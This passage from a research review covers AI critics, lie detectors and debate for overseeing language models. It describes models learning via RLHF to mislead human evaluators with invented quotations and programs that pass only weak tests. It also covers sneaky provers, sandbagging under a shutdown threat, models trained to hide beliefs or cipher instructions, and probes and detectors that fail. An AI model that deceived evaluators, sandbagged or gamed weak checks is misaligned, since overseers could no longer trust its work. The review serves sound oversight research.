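The original test would have shown almost none of this improvement. F1 on news comments rose by only 0.4, while false alarms on Reddit fell by more than half. The source of the arguments changed here, but the subject and the types of fallacy stayed broadly the same.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Singh trained each version only once. Singh also chose to use three copies by comparing versions on the same 300 arguments used for the final results, so that choice may partly fit the test set. The pairs also differ in more than logic. In one pair, the valid argument says a plant died from lack of light, while the fallacious one blames rock music. A detector could learn to flag silly conclusions, which would not help it catch a plausible fallacy. The improved detector still missed some appeals to pity and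 treated fair questions about a source's funding as personal attacks.

Even the improved rate would be a problem in ordinary use. If 100 of 1,000 arguments were fallacious, the detector would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 900.

A prompted model did better without any training. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to answer "valid" or "fallacy" and given a one-line definition of each, it wrongly flagged 9.3% of valid arguments and caught 98% of fallacies. But when the model was asked only whether the argument had a logical fallacy, it wrongly flagged 54% of valid arguments. Singh argues that the trained detector is more dependable because it doesn't need a prompt. That matters if users write their own prompts, but a developer can choose a good prompt and keep using it.

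### From passing tests to code that people keep

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied a change in what counts as success. Their critic reviews the work of AI coding agents. Benchmarks count an attempt as successful if the code passes a set of tests. For real use, the researchers measured whether developers merged the change into their project, and code survival, the share of the agent's lines still present in the final merged version. If an agent writes 100 lines and 60 remain, survival is 0.6.

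These outcomes are hard to collect. The researchers divided real conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent reported that it had finished. For 6% of segments they could tell whether the code was merged, and for 4% how much of it survived. Both outcomes are imperfect measures of quality, since a developer might merge a poor change after fixing it or reject a good one for unrelated reasons.

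To use the other segments, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 label each one for 24 features, which they call rubrics. These include whether the agent skipped testing, whether it misunderstood the request, and whether the user then asked it to undo the work. A 4-billion-parameter critic learned to predict both these features and the outcome. It outputs probabilities rather than written critiques, but a judge could use a prediction such as "insufficient testing" as a hint about where to look.

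The researchers trained one critic only on benchmark attempts and others on real segments too. They measured how well each critic predicted real outcomes and how often it picked a working solution from eight attempts at a benchmark task.

| Training | AUROC on real outcomes | Working solution picked |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.48 (merged), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merged or not | 0.64 | 57.1% |
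| Merged or not, with rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival with rubrics: did all the code survive? | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival with rubrics: did at least half survive? | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival with rubrics: what share survived? | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on the benchmark predicted real outcomes no better than guessing, which is evidence against transfer from tests to real work, even within programming. But it was trained on only 4,238 attempts and also chose worse than chance on the benchmark itself, so it may have been a bad critic, and a stronger one trained on tests might do better on real outcomes.

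Adding rubrics improved the prediction of real outcomes in only one of four versions, the one in which the critic had to predict whether all the code survived. AUROC for survival rose from 0.65 to 0.69 in that version and fell in the other three. The rubrics helped more on the benchmark, where three of the four versions chose much better than critics without rubrics. So the labels from real conversations mostly improved performance on test problems, though a user of the critic would want the improvement to be mostly on real work.

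Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is a better training signal than merging, because AUROC was 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merging. But the two critics were predicting different outcomes, and without rubrics the scores were 0.65 and 0.64.

### When the author model changes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four of the eight attempts at each benchmark task. The survival critic without rubrics beat random choice by 7.0 points when choosing among Sonnet's attempts, but did 8.1 points worse than random choice on Opus's. The best critic with rubrics gained 3.9 points on Sonnet and 2.6 on Opus, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that rubrics teach the critic about mistakes common to both models. Another rubric version lost 1.2 points on Opus, so this doesn't hold for rubrics in general.

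The best critic's gain was much larger, 15.9 points, when it chose from all eight attempts. Some of that gain may come from recognizing which model wrote an attempt and preferring the better model. That would be useful for picking solutions, but it isn't the same as finding their flaws. Counting how often the critic chose each model's attempts would help show how much it relied on this.

A similar problem affects *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which reports that a model trained to use tools over many turns was better at judging reasoning than models trained on other single subjects. It scored 95.3 on competition mathematics and 81.1 on graduate-level science, though it was trained on neither. But each model judged its own solutions, and some models' errors may have been easier to spot.

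*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) has a better baseline, a prompted version of the same model its critic was trained from. The researchers train the critic on questions that require combining several facts, then test it on web research and customer service, including with author models it has not seen. Changing the task and the author together can show whether any skill survives both changes, but not which change does more harm. There is also no critic trained on customer service for comparison, so the design can't show how much of the possible gain carries over.

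The table lists what changed in the main transfer tests. None of these tests required the critic to describe what was wrong in the new setting.

| Study | What changed | What the test measured | Comparison trained in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Subject and types of error | Choice among solutions | Yes, on all subjects together |
| *LogicJitter* | Subject, types of error and author | True-or-false verdicts | Yes, but poorly trained |
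| Singh | Source of the arguments | Verdicts and false alarms | No |
| Wang and colleagues, real outcomes | Meaning of success | Prediction of merging and survival | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, Sonnet and Opus | Author | Choice among attempts | No |
| *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* | Task, and in some tests author | Author's success with the critic's help | No |

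## Detecting deliberate deception: misleading arguments and lies

Specialists refined the deceptive solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus by hand. A model trained with a reward for fooling the critic can write misleading arguments much faster than they can.

### Training a verifier against an author that tries to fool it

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, the prover earns rewards for solutions that convince the verifier, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

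Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores from this verifier in both roles.

The next round starts with fresh copies of both models and adds the latest prover's solutions to the verifier's training data. The verifier therefore trains on wrong solutions that fooled earlier verifiers.

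The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average score of other solutions to the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, at or below average | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts persuasion ahead of correctness, so it penalizes a helpful prover more for a correct solution that scores below average than for a wrong one that scores slightly above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first by giving a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the prover's role, but this made the verifier robust less consistently. They suspect that provers in the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the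 mathematics.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers tested it by training new provers to attack it in three ways. When the verifier was trained with a hundredth of the prover's initial training compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth of the compute, two of the attacks kept working until round four. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

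The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions also became subtler. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single wrong step, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. Contractors with limited time got worse at judging these solutions from round to round, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Contractors got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though no human had taken part in the training.

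The helpful prover solved more problems than before training, but fewer than a prover rewarded only for correct answers. That second prover's solutions became long and largely unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution found them hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy gap between the two provers a legibility tax. They think developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem without regard for readability and training another to rewrite the solution for readers.

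The researchers also suggest using the sneaky prover to produce flawed solutions for training critics. But the method checks only final answers against an answer key, so the sneaky prover never learns to reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and the verifier learns to approve such solutions. The experiment used a single set of easy problems, so it provides no evidence about transfer to harder ones.

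### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

A model can learn to write misleading arguments even if nobody rewards it for being wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards that approximate human approval and then had people judge model outputs on two tasks. In the story task described earlier, a model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

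The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from ratings of arguments about stories, and the other from general comparisons of chatbot answers. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted a wrong output on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
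|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On the story questions, the trained models invented or selected quotations that supported their answers and contradicted themselves less often than before. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing between the two answers.

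Shortening the stories makes these results unreliable, and it also makes it doubtful that the model was being deceptive. When the relevant passage has been cut, the model is arguing for a guess and may have no evidence that the guess is false.

Missing text can't explain the programming results, but the reward there was also deliberately weak. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests, because the researchers had found that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests. After training, wrong programs could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complex control flow and fewer helper functions.

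The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward depends on checks no more thorough than a hurried reviewer's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model did become more accurate, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. A critic that found the cases people forgot to test would have removed much of the problem, whether or not the deception was deliberate.

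Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). An earlier probe had detected flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993 in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them whenever a trigger appeared. But a similar probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to satisfy weak tests. It may have failed because this model didn't represent its own programs as wrong.

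### Establishing that a model lied

To study lies, researchers need evidence that a model believed the opposite of what it said. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published in August, collected this evidence in four steps:

1. They asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again under pressure, for example from an assigned role or a threat, and looked for a contradiction.
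3. They challenged the model by asking "Are you sure?" to see whether it would repeat the false answer.
4. They had GPT-5 review the candidates, with access to the correct answers and other background information.

Earlier lie detectors were often trained on lies written by people or other models. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that this was why the detectors worked badly on new kinds of lies, so they collected lies that each model had generated itself. Their dataset has about 200,000 labeled examples, covering 12 settings and eight families of open models.

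| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | A model playing a publicist denies a client's criminal conviction, which it confirms when asked neutrally |
| Sandbagging | The prompt warns that a chess rating above 1,200 means permanent shutdown, and the model picks a worse move |
| Unfaithful reasoning | The model picks a wrong answer marked with a star, then justifies it without mentioning the star |
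| Sycophancy | The model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion against its earlier answer |
| Roleplay | A model playing a drug company's spokesperson blames a recall on packaging and conceals possible contamination |

GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels, and many of the changes involved sycophancy. The original labels counted any switch toward the user's opinion as a lie, but a model that isn't sure of an answer may give a different one each time. If it switches away from the user's opinion nearly as often as toward it, most of the switches are probably random. In a related setting that tests whether a model judges a message differently when it is presented as the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

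The reviewed labels are uncertain too. GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, but the comparison used one annotator and five or ten examples of each type. GPT-5's instructions were also to look for conflicts between the model's statements and the evidence, not to infer intent. This makes the labels more consistent, but also closer to labels for false statements.

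Annotators who disagree about a flaw can recheck the solution, but deciding whether the model lied may require evidence about it that none of them has.

### What fine-tuning taught the lie detectors

Hopkins and colleagues first tested models without any additional training. They either asked the model directly whether it had lied or showed it the conversation and asked whether "the assistant" was lying. Models of every size did better with the third-person question. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked about its own honesty.

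The researchers then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma-3 family, which had room to improve. Each detector read a conversation and answered yes or no, without explaining. They trained it on half of the lie types, using about 5,000 examples split equally between lies and truths, and tested it on both halves.

| Detector | Lies tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, prompted | Various types and prompts | 0.46–0.80 |
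| Gemma-3, prompted | Types used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3, fine-tuned | Types used in training | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3, fine-tuned | Other types | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | Various types | 0.98–0.99 |

The 0.60 in this table is the prompted score on the types of lies used in training, so it is not the baseline for the fine-tuned detector's score of more than 0.70 on new types. Hopkins and colleagues report that the fine-tuned detector barely beat the prompted baseline on the new types, so that baseline must have been close to 0.70.

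The difference affects any estimate of transfer. Suppose training directly on the other types would also have produced an AUROC of 0.95. With a detector score of 0.725 and a baseline of 0.60, transfer would be 36%. If the true baseline was 0.70, a figure chosen here for illustration, transfer was 10%.

The detectors transferred between similar settings. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make ASCII art helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve sandbagging, or pretending to lack an ability. Training on one form of sycophancy helped them detect others. But detectors trained on other types of lies almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't help them detect deception in roleplay.

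Detectors trained on one type of lie generalized badly to the rest, and so did detectors trained on several types together. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and longer training didn't fix this. Varied errors did help models check claims against documents in *SynClaimEval*, but every false claim there conflicted with a document the model could read. The types of lie these detectors faced may have much less in common.

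In most of the published examples, the model tells the truth after a neutral prompt and lies after one that applies pressure. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing the threat, the star or the request for something harmful, much as Singh's fallacy detector relied on words such as "studies". A stricter test would include many cases where a model tells the truth under the same pressure.

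Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. The first is that a model may not have access to the cause of its own answer. When it picks a starred answer and then justifies it, the process that writes the justification may have no information about the star's influence. The model would then be generating a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training on its behavior could not teach it to report a cause it can't detect. The better results with third-person questions fit this explanation, because a model reading a transcript doesn't need access to the cause of its own answer.

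The second explanation is that some of the "lies" are reflexes. A stick insect misleads other animals without planning to. Similarly, a model that isn't sure of an answer may adopt the user's opinion because of how the question is worded. The third explanation is that playing a role can temporarily change what the model believes. The spokesperson's account of the recall would then contradict the model's neutral answer without being a lie, and a detector trained on such cases would learn to detect a change of context.

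The second and third explanations are about the labels. If either is right, the settings don't share one kind of behavior that a detector could learn to recognize, and even a perfect detector of deliberate lies would score badly. The experiment can't distinguish this from a failure of training. Either way, a detector's high score on familiar types is weak evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

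The result has other limits. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, and they stopped after five passes through the data. They tested artificial settings, not strategic deception in ordinary use. Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B gave inconclusive results, partly because the model already scored so well with prompting alone that it had little room to improve.

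Those prompted scores of 0.98 to 0.99 are encouraging, but they don't establish that large models can reliably recognize deception. In some settings, the conversation contains an instruction to lie. Some prompts also used the same definitions of lying that GPT-5 had used for the labels, so the scores may partly reflect two capable models applying the same rules in the same way. Even so, large prompted models are a strong baseline for anyone building a detector by fine-tuning a small model.

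### Lies that models were told to tell and lies they learned in training

Other studies have found similarly small gains from training. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models in five settings without using labeled examples from those settings. They excluded such examples because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers.

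In one setting, the researchers trained a model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. When someone asks what the secret instruction means, the model says it isn't aware of one. Someone who can't read the cipher can't tell from this answer whether the model is being honest, even though the model has shown that it can follow such instructions.

Asking the lying models to classify statements as true or false gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five settings. The best method raised this to 0.88 by first fine-tuning the models to confess to harmful instructions and earlier lies in unrelated conversations. The same kind of training had a larger effect on the models' original answers, raising the share that were honest from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when combined with a prompt that encouraged honesty. Teaching a model to be honest may be more productive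 than teaching it to label lies, although the researchers didn't compare their method with a detector trained on labeled lies.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. Two common kinds of detector did little better than chance on it in many settings. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that such results are hard to interpret because the trained models may not have been lying. Fine-tuning a model to call the sky green could change its belief or teach it a fixed response. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

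Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model's hidden belief is that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine word forms. If the user asks directly, it answers that it has no information about their gender.

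The reasoning might be a trained habit, so the researchers also tested the models on new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. Models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on the older base model and 78% when built on the newer one. Models that pretended to be bad at mathematics reasoned about pretending on 94% of new problems.

The researchers compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the detectors' median scores on models prompted to lie and on models that learned to lie in training.

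| Detector | What it uses | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro as judge | Written reasoning and answer | – | 0.82 |

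The judge had an advantage partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the written reasoning. A model that did not reveal its reasoning, or learned to write misleading reasoning, could be much harder to catch this way.

Training also can't be blamed for all of the decline in the other scores, because the two groups of models lied about different things, mostly trivia in the first group and their own hidden behavior in the second. To separate these causes, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models written instructions to hide their belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these models too, which suggests that both methods have trouble with this kind of lie whether or not a model was trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so its decline on the trained models probably does come from training.

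Some of the lost accuracy may also be recoverable. The Apollo probe's AUROC on trained models was still 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the cutoff, set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated lies from honest answers. Mistakes in setting the cutoff can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. The study that introduced this probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

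A more basic limit of all these tests is that they contain only lies that somebody could detect in some way. To include a lie, researchers need evidence that the model believed something else, and getting that evidence is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other checks on a model.

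None of these models had been trained to evade the detectors. As *Avoiding AI Deception* explains, training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest, but it can also make it better at fooling the detector.

### Whether a critic needs to detect intent

A judge deciding whether to accept an argument usually only needs to find the flaw. The argument that 1,001 is prime fails because 7 divides 1,001, whether its author left that out on purpose or never checked. A judge can confirm this by division, but has no comparable way to confirm that the author was lying. Training a critic on flaws also avoids the need for labels about beliefs, which Hopkins and colleagues found hard to get right.

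The best text-only lie detectors work much like critics. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a month-long competition in July 2026, in which 19 teams tried to detect lies by models with up to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a judge model with only 9 billion parameters. The judge first answered each question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then broke the reply into factual claims and decided whether the reply was honest. EleutherAI instructed it to call a reply deceptive if even one confident claim was false.

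This method reached an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect models raised it only to 0.945. EleutherAI also tested five probes on a wider range of lies, and every one of them ranked honest statements above lies on at least one dataset. A rival team overtook EleutherAI on the last day with a fine-tuned detector that reached about 0.95 from text alone, so fine-tuning can work well on some collections of lies. But these scores come from validation data that the teams had been submitting to for weeks, and the organizers had not yet announced results on the hidden test set.

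An EleutherAI experiment shows that a judge can appear to detect lies even when the replies contain no sign of lying. The researchers picked 60 trivia questions that a suspect model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, an apology and a statement that the model didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three judges still separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. Checking whether a 9-billion-parameter judge could answer the question separated them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too.

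That shortcut fails when the author knows more than the judge, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for. A critic is more likely to succeed in that case if the flaw is in the reasoning, because it may notice an invalid step even without knowing the answer. If the argument is internally consistent but relies on a false claim that only the author could check, both critics and text-only lie detectors have little evidence of the deception.

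When a deceptive text contains no flaw, detecting the deception requires evidence about what the author believes. For example, a reader can't refute a model's denial that it has a hidden goal by examining the denial. A model could also hold back its best work. In the chess example, a strong player can see that the move is bad, but a research plan can be sound and still be much worse than the one the model could have written. Detecting this requires evidence of what the model can do when it has no reason to hold back.

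Intent also affects what a judge should do after finding a flaw. If the model made an honest mistake, the judge can correct that step and keep the rest of the argument. If the model inserted the flaw deliberately to support a false conclusion, the judge has reason to recheck everything else the model wrote, including work that passed an earlier review.

Most of the studies above define a lie without reference to intent, so we could not answer that second question from a high score on their tests. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer as part of the exercise, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. The competition's definition counts this as a lie even though the model has told the reader the truth. A critic would flag the false sentence and could add that the same reply gives the correct location, which is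 enough for a reader who only wants to know where Ankara is.

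## Do critiques help the people and models who must decide?

A critique that correctly identifies a false sentence is useful only if it helps the judge make a better decision. Researchers can test this by having judges evaluate answers with and without critiques, then comparing their decisions with an answer key.

### A weaker model judging a stronger one

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran such a test on problems whose solutions a program could check. A stronger model, the proposer, solved each problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could always see the problem and the solution. The main comparison was between two kinds of help:

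- In consultancy, the proposer argues for its own solution, and the judge hears from nobody else.
- In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as the critic. It reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and argues for its view while the proposer argues for the solution.

Neither model had to defend a position it rejected. The critics were ordinary prompted models, not fine-tuned to find flaws, so the experiment tests how judges use a capable critic's objections, not what critic training adds.

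The coding problems were 976 programming competition tasks from the CodeContests+ dataset. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid. The last column below shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
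|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. But the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing is partly due to a weak consultancy baseline. The original prompt encouraged judges to be skeptical, which made them reject many correct solutions. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score and reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. They didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

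Judges improved mostly at recognizing wrong solutions. F1 rose by 21 to 25 points on wrong solutions, compared with 4 to 7 points on right ones. In consultancy, the proposer's arguments made judges more likely to accept any solution, right or wrong.

In the three successful pairings, 94 to 99% of the judge's verdicts were the same whether it saw a full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In theory, further rounds let a judge settle questions about computations too large to check directly, but these problems may have been small enough for a single objection to decide. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the verdicts, so later rounds could still be useful in training.

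### Why skill at checking was not enough

Models are often better at judging solutions than at producing them, a difference called the generator–verifier gap. In this experiment, the stronger models solved 60 to 74% of the problems but judged 76 to 91% of solutions correctly. This comparison overstates their skill at judging, because a model could match its own solving rate by approving every solution.

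Every pairing had such a gap, including the two in which debate didn't help. The gap is between the stronger model's own accuracy at solving problems and at judging solutions, but a critic helps only if it gives the judge information it lacks. Suppose the stronger model solves 65% of problems and judges 80% of solutions correctly. If the weaker judge also gets 80% right on its own, the critic has little to add.

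That is roughly what happened in the two unsuccessful pairings. The critic's macro-F1 was 0.7 points higher than the unaided judge's in the smaller Qwen pairing and slightly lower in the gpt-oss pairing. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The judges in the unsuccessful pairings also did less checking when a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the consultancies, 31% of the debates, and 16% of the cases where it saw only the critic's opening statement. Otherwise, it tended to summarize what the critic had said. These rates are rough because the code reviews sampled about 20 transcripts per type of verdict. They also cover only cases in which the judge was right, so they don't show how often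 it checked before making a mistake.

The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and the two without a better critic were also the two without a judge that checked. Those two pairings also had some of the weaker models. To separate the causes, researchers would need a pairing in which the critic is much better than the judge but the judge doesn't check.

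In the three successes, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and got labels of about the same quality. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be wrong or dishonest. But these critics were free to give their honest opinion and had no reason to mislead, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a weaker judge would resist a misleading critique.

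### One objection checked and one ignored

The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a coding problem in which the critique changed the verdict. The program was given two numbers, n and s, and had to build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A rooted tree branches from a single node called the root, and a node's subtree is that node and everything below it.

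Some totals are impossible. The root's subtree always contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one node, itself. The total is therefore at least

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

A star, in which every other node is attached directly to the root, has this total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5.

The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it would try to build a tree that can't exist. In the consultancy, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, wrote a table of its checks and accepted the program. It never tried an input that would expose the weak test. In the debate, the critic stated the correct minimum for s and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge derived the minimum for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

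The other case comes from the gpt-oss pairing. A program used a formula that was correct for n ≥ 1 but wrong for n = 0, and the critic flagged the error. The judge could have confirmed this by tracing the code. With n = 0, the loop never runs, the variable m keeps its starting value of 1, and the program prints 4, which is wrong. But the judge wrote a table falsely stating that the program handled n = 0 separately, and confidently dismissed the objection.

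The second objection was probably easier to check than the first, since it required following a few lines of code and no proof. The theory assumes that a judge can check the objection, but this isn't enough, because the judge also has to check it. Both mistaken judges wrote tables that looked like careful checking, so anyone auditing a judge has to compare such tables with the code.

The researchers also found that a correct objection may not help on some problems. In pilot debates on mathematics, the models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps, even on recently released olympiad problems. If the judge has to rule only on the final answer, a valid criticism of one of those steps could lead it to the wrong verdict.

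### Earlier debate experiments

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when judges can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from giving judges evidence they lacked. Some older comparisons also put consultancy at a disadvantage by making consultants defend wrong answers. Khan and Kenton's teams did not fine-tune their debaters to win. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained their debaters by having a model debate itself, and this made model judges more accurate.

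### People who see a model's suggested answers

In OpenAI's earlier experiments, critiques helped contractors list more flaws but didn't clearly help them choose the better of two answers. Several studies from 2026 measure people's final decisions, but they gave people suggested answers, answers to parts of a question, or recommendations rather than critiques. They are indirect evidence about critics, but they do show what people do when a model's contribution is wrong.

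*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 crowd workers to questions about facts, long documents, deception and other subjects. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some workers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% without this help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

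The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.213). Workers tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. But this comparison used only 122 questions, so it can't rule out a useful gain where the model was wrong. It also doesn't establish that the two gains differ, even though only one was statistically significant.

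In another test, the model split each question into parts and asked people to answer the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but had no effect on three sets of questions about deception. The model had divided conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and never included a question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

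### How stable accuracy can hide missed errors

A larger study found that people with help did worse where the model was wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 crowd workers answer 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI. Examples include whether a household robot should refuse a task and whether an assistant's last message was deceptive. For every question, the researchers collected three answers in each of these conditions and counted the most common one:

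- People answered alone.
- People saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a brief reason. The order was random and the model's confidence was hidden.
- Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to complete the rest.

Overall accuracy was 62.5% for people alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. The next table scales the Sonnet results to 1,000 questions and splits them by whether Sonnet was right when it answered on its own.

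| | Correct where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | Correct where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's candidates | 71 | 546 | 617 |

People with help got 48 more answers right than people without it on the questions Sonnet got right, and 56 fewer on the questions it got wrong. The total fell by only 8, even though accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Gemini's subtasks had a similar effect, lowering accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

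The 36.7% is how often people working alone answered correctly on questions that Sonnet got wrong. They never saw Sonnet's answers, but a newsletter by Illingworth (2026), *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes these figures as the share of the AI's mistakes that people caught. The newsletter also attributes the study to Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. Each had one author on the paper, and the lead author works at Sampura Research.

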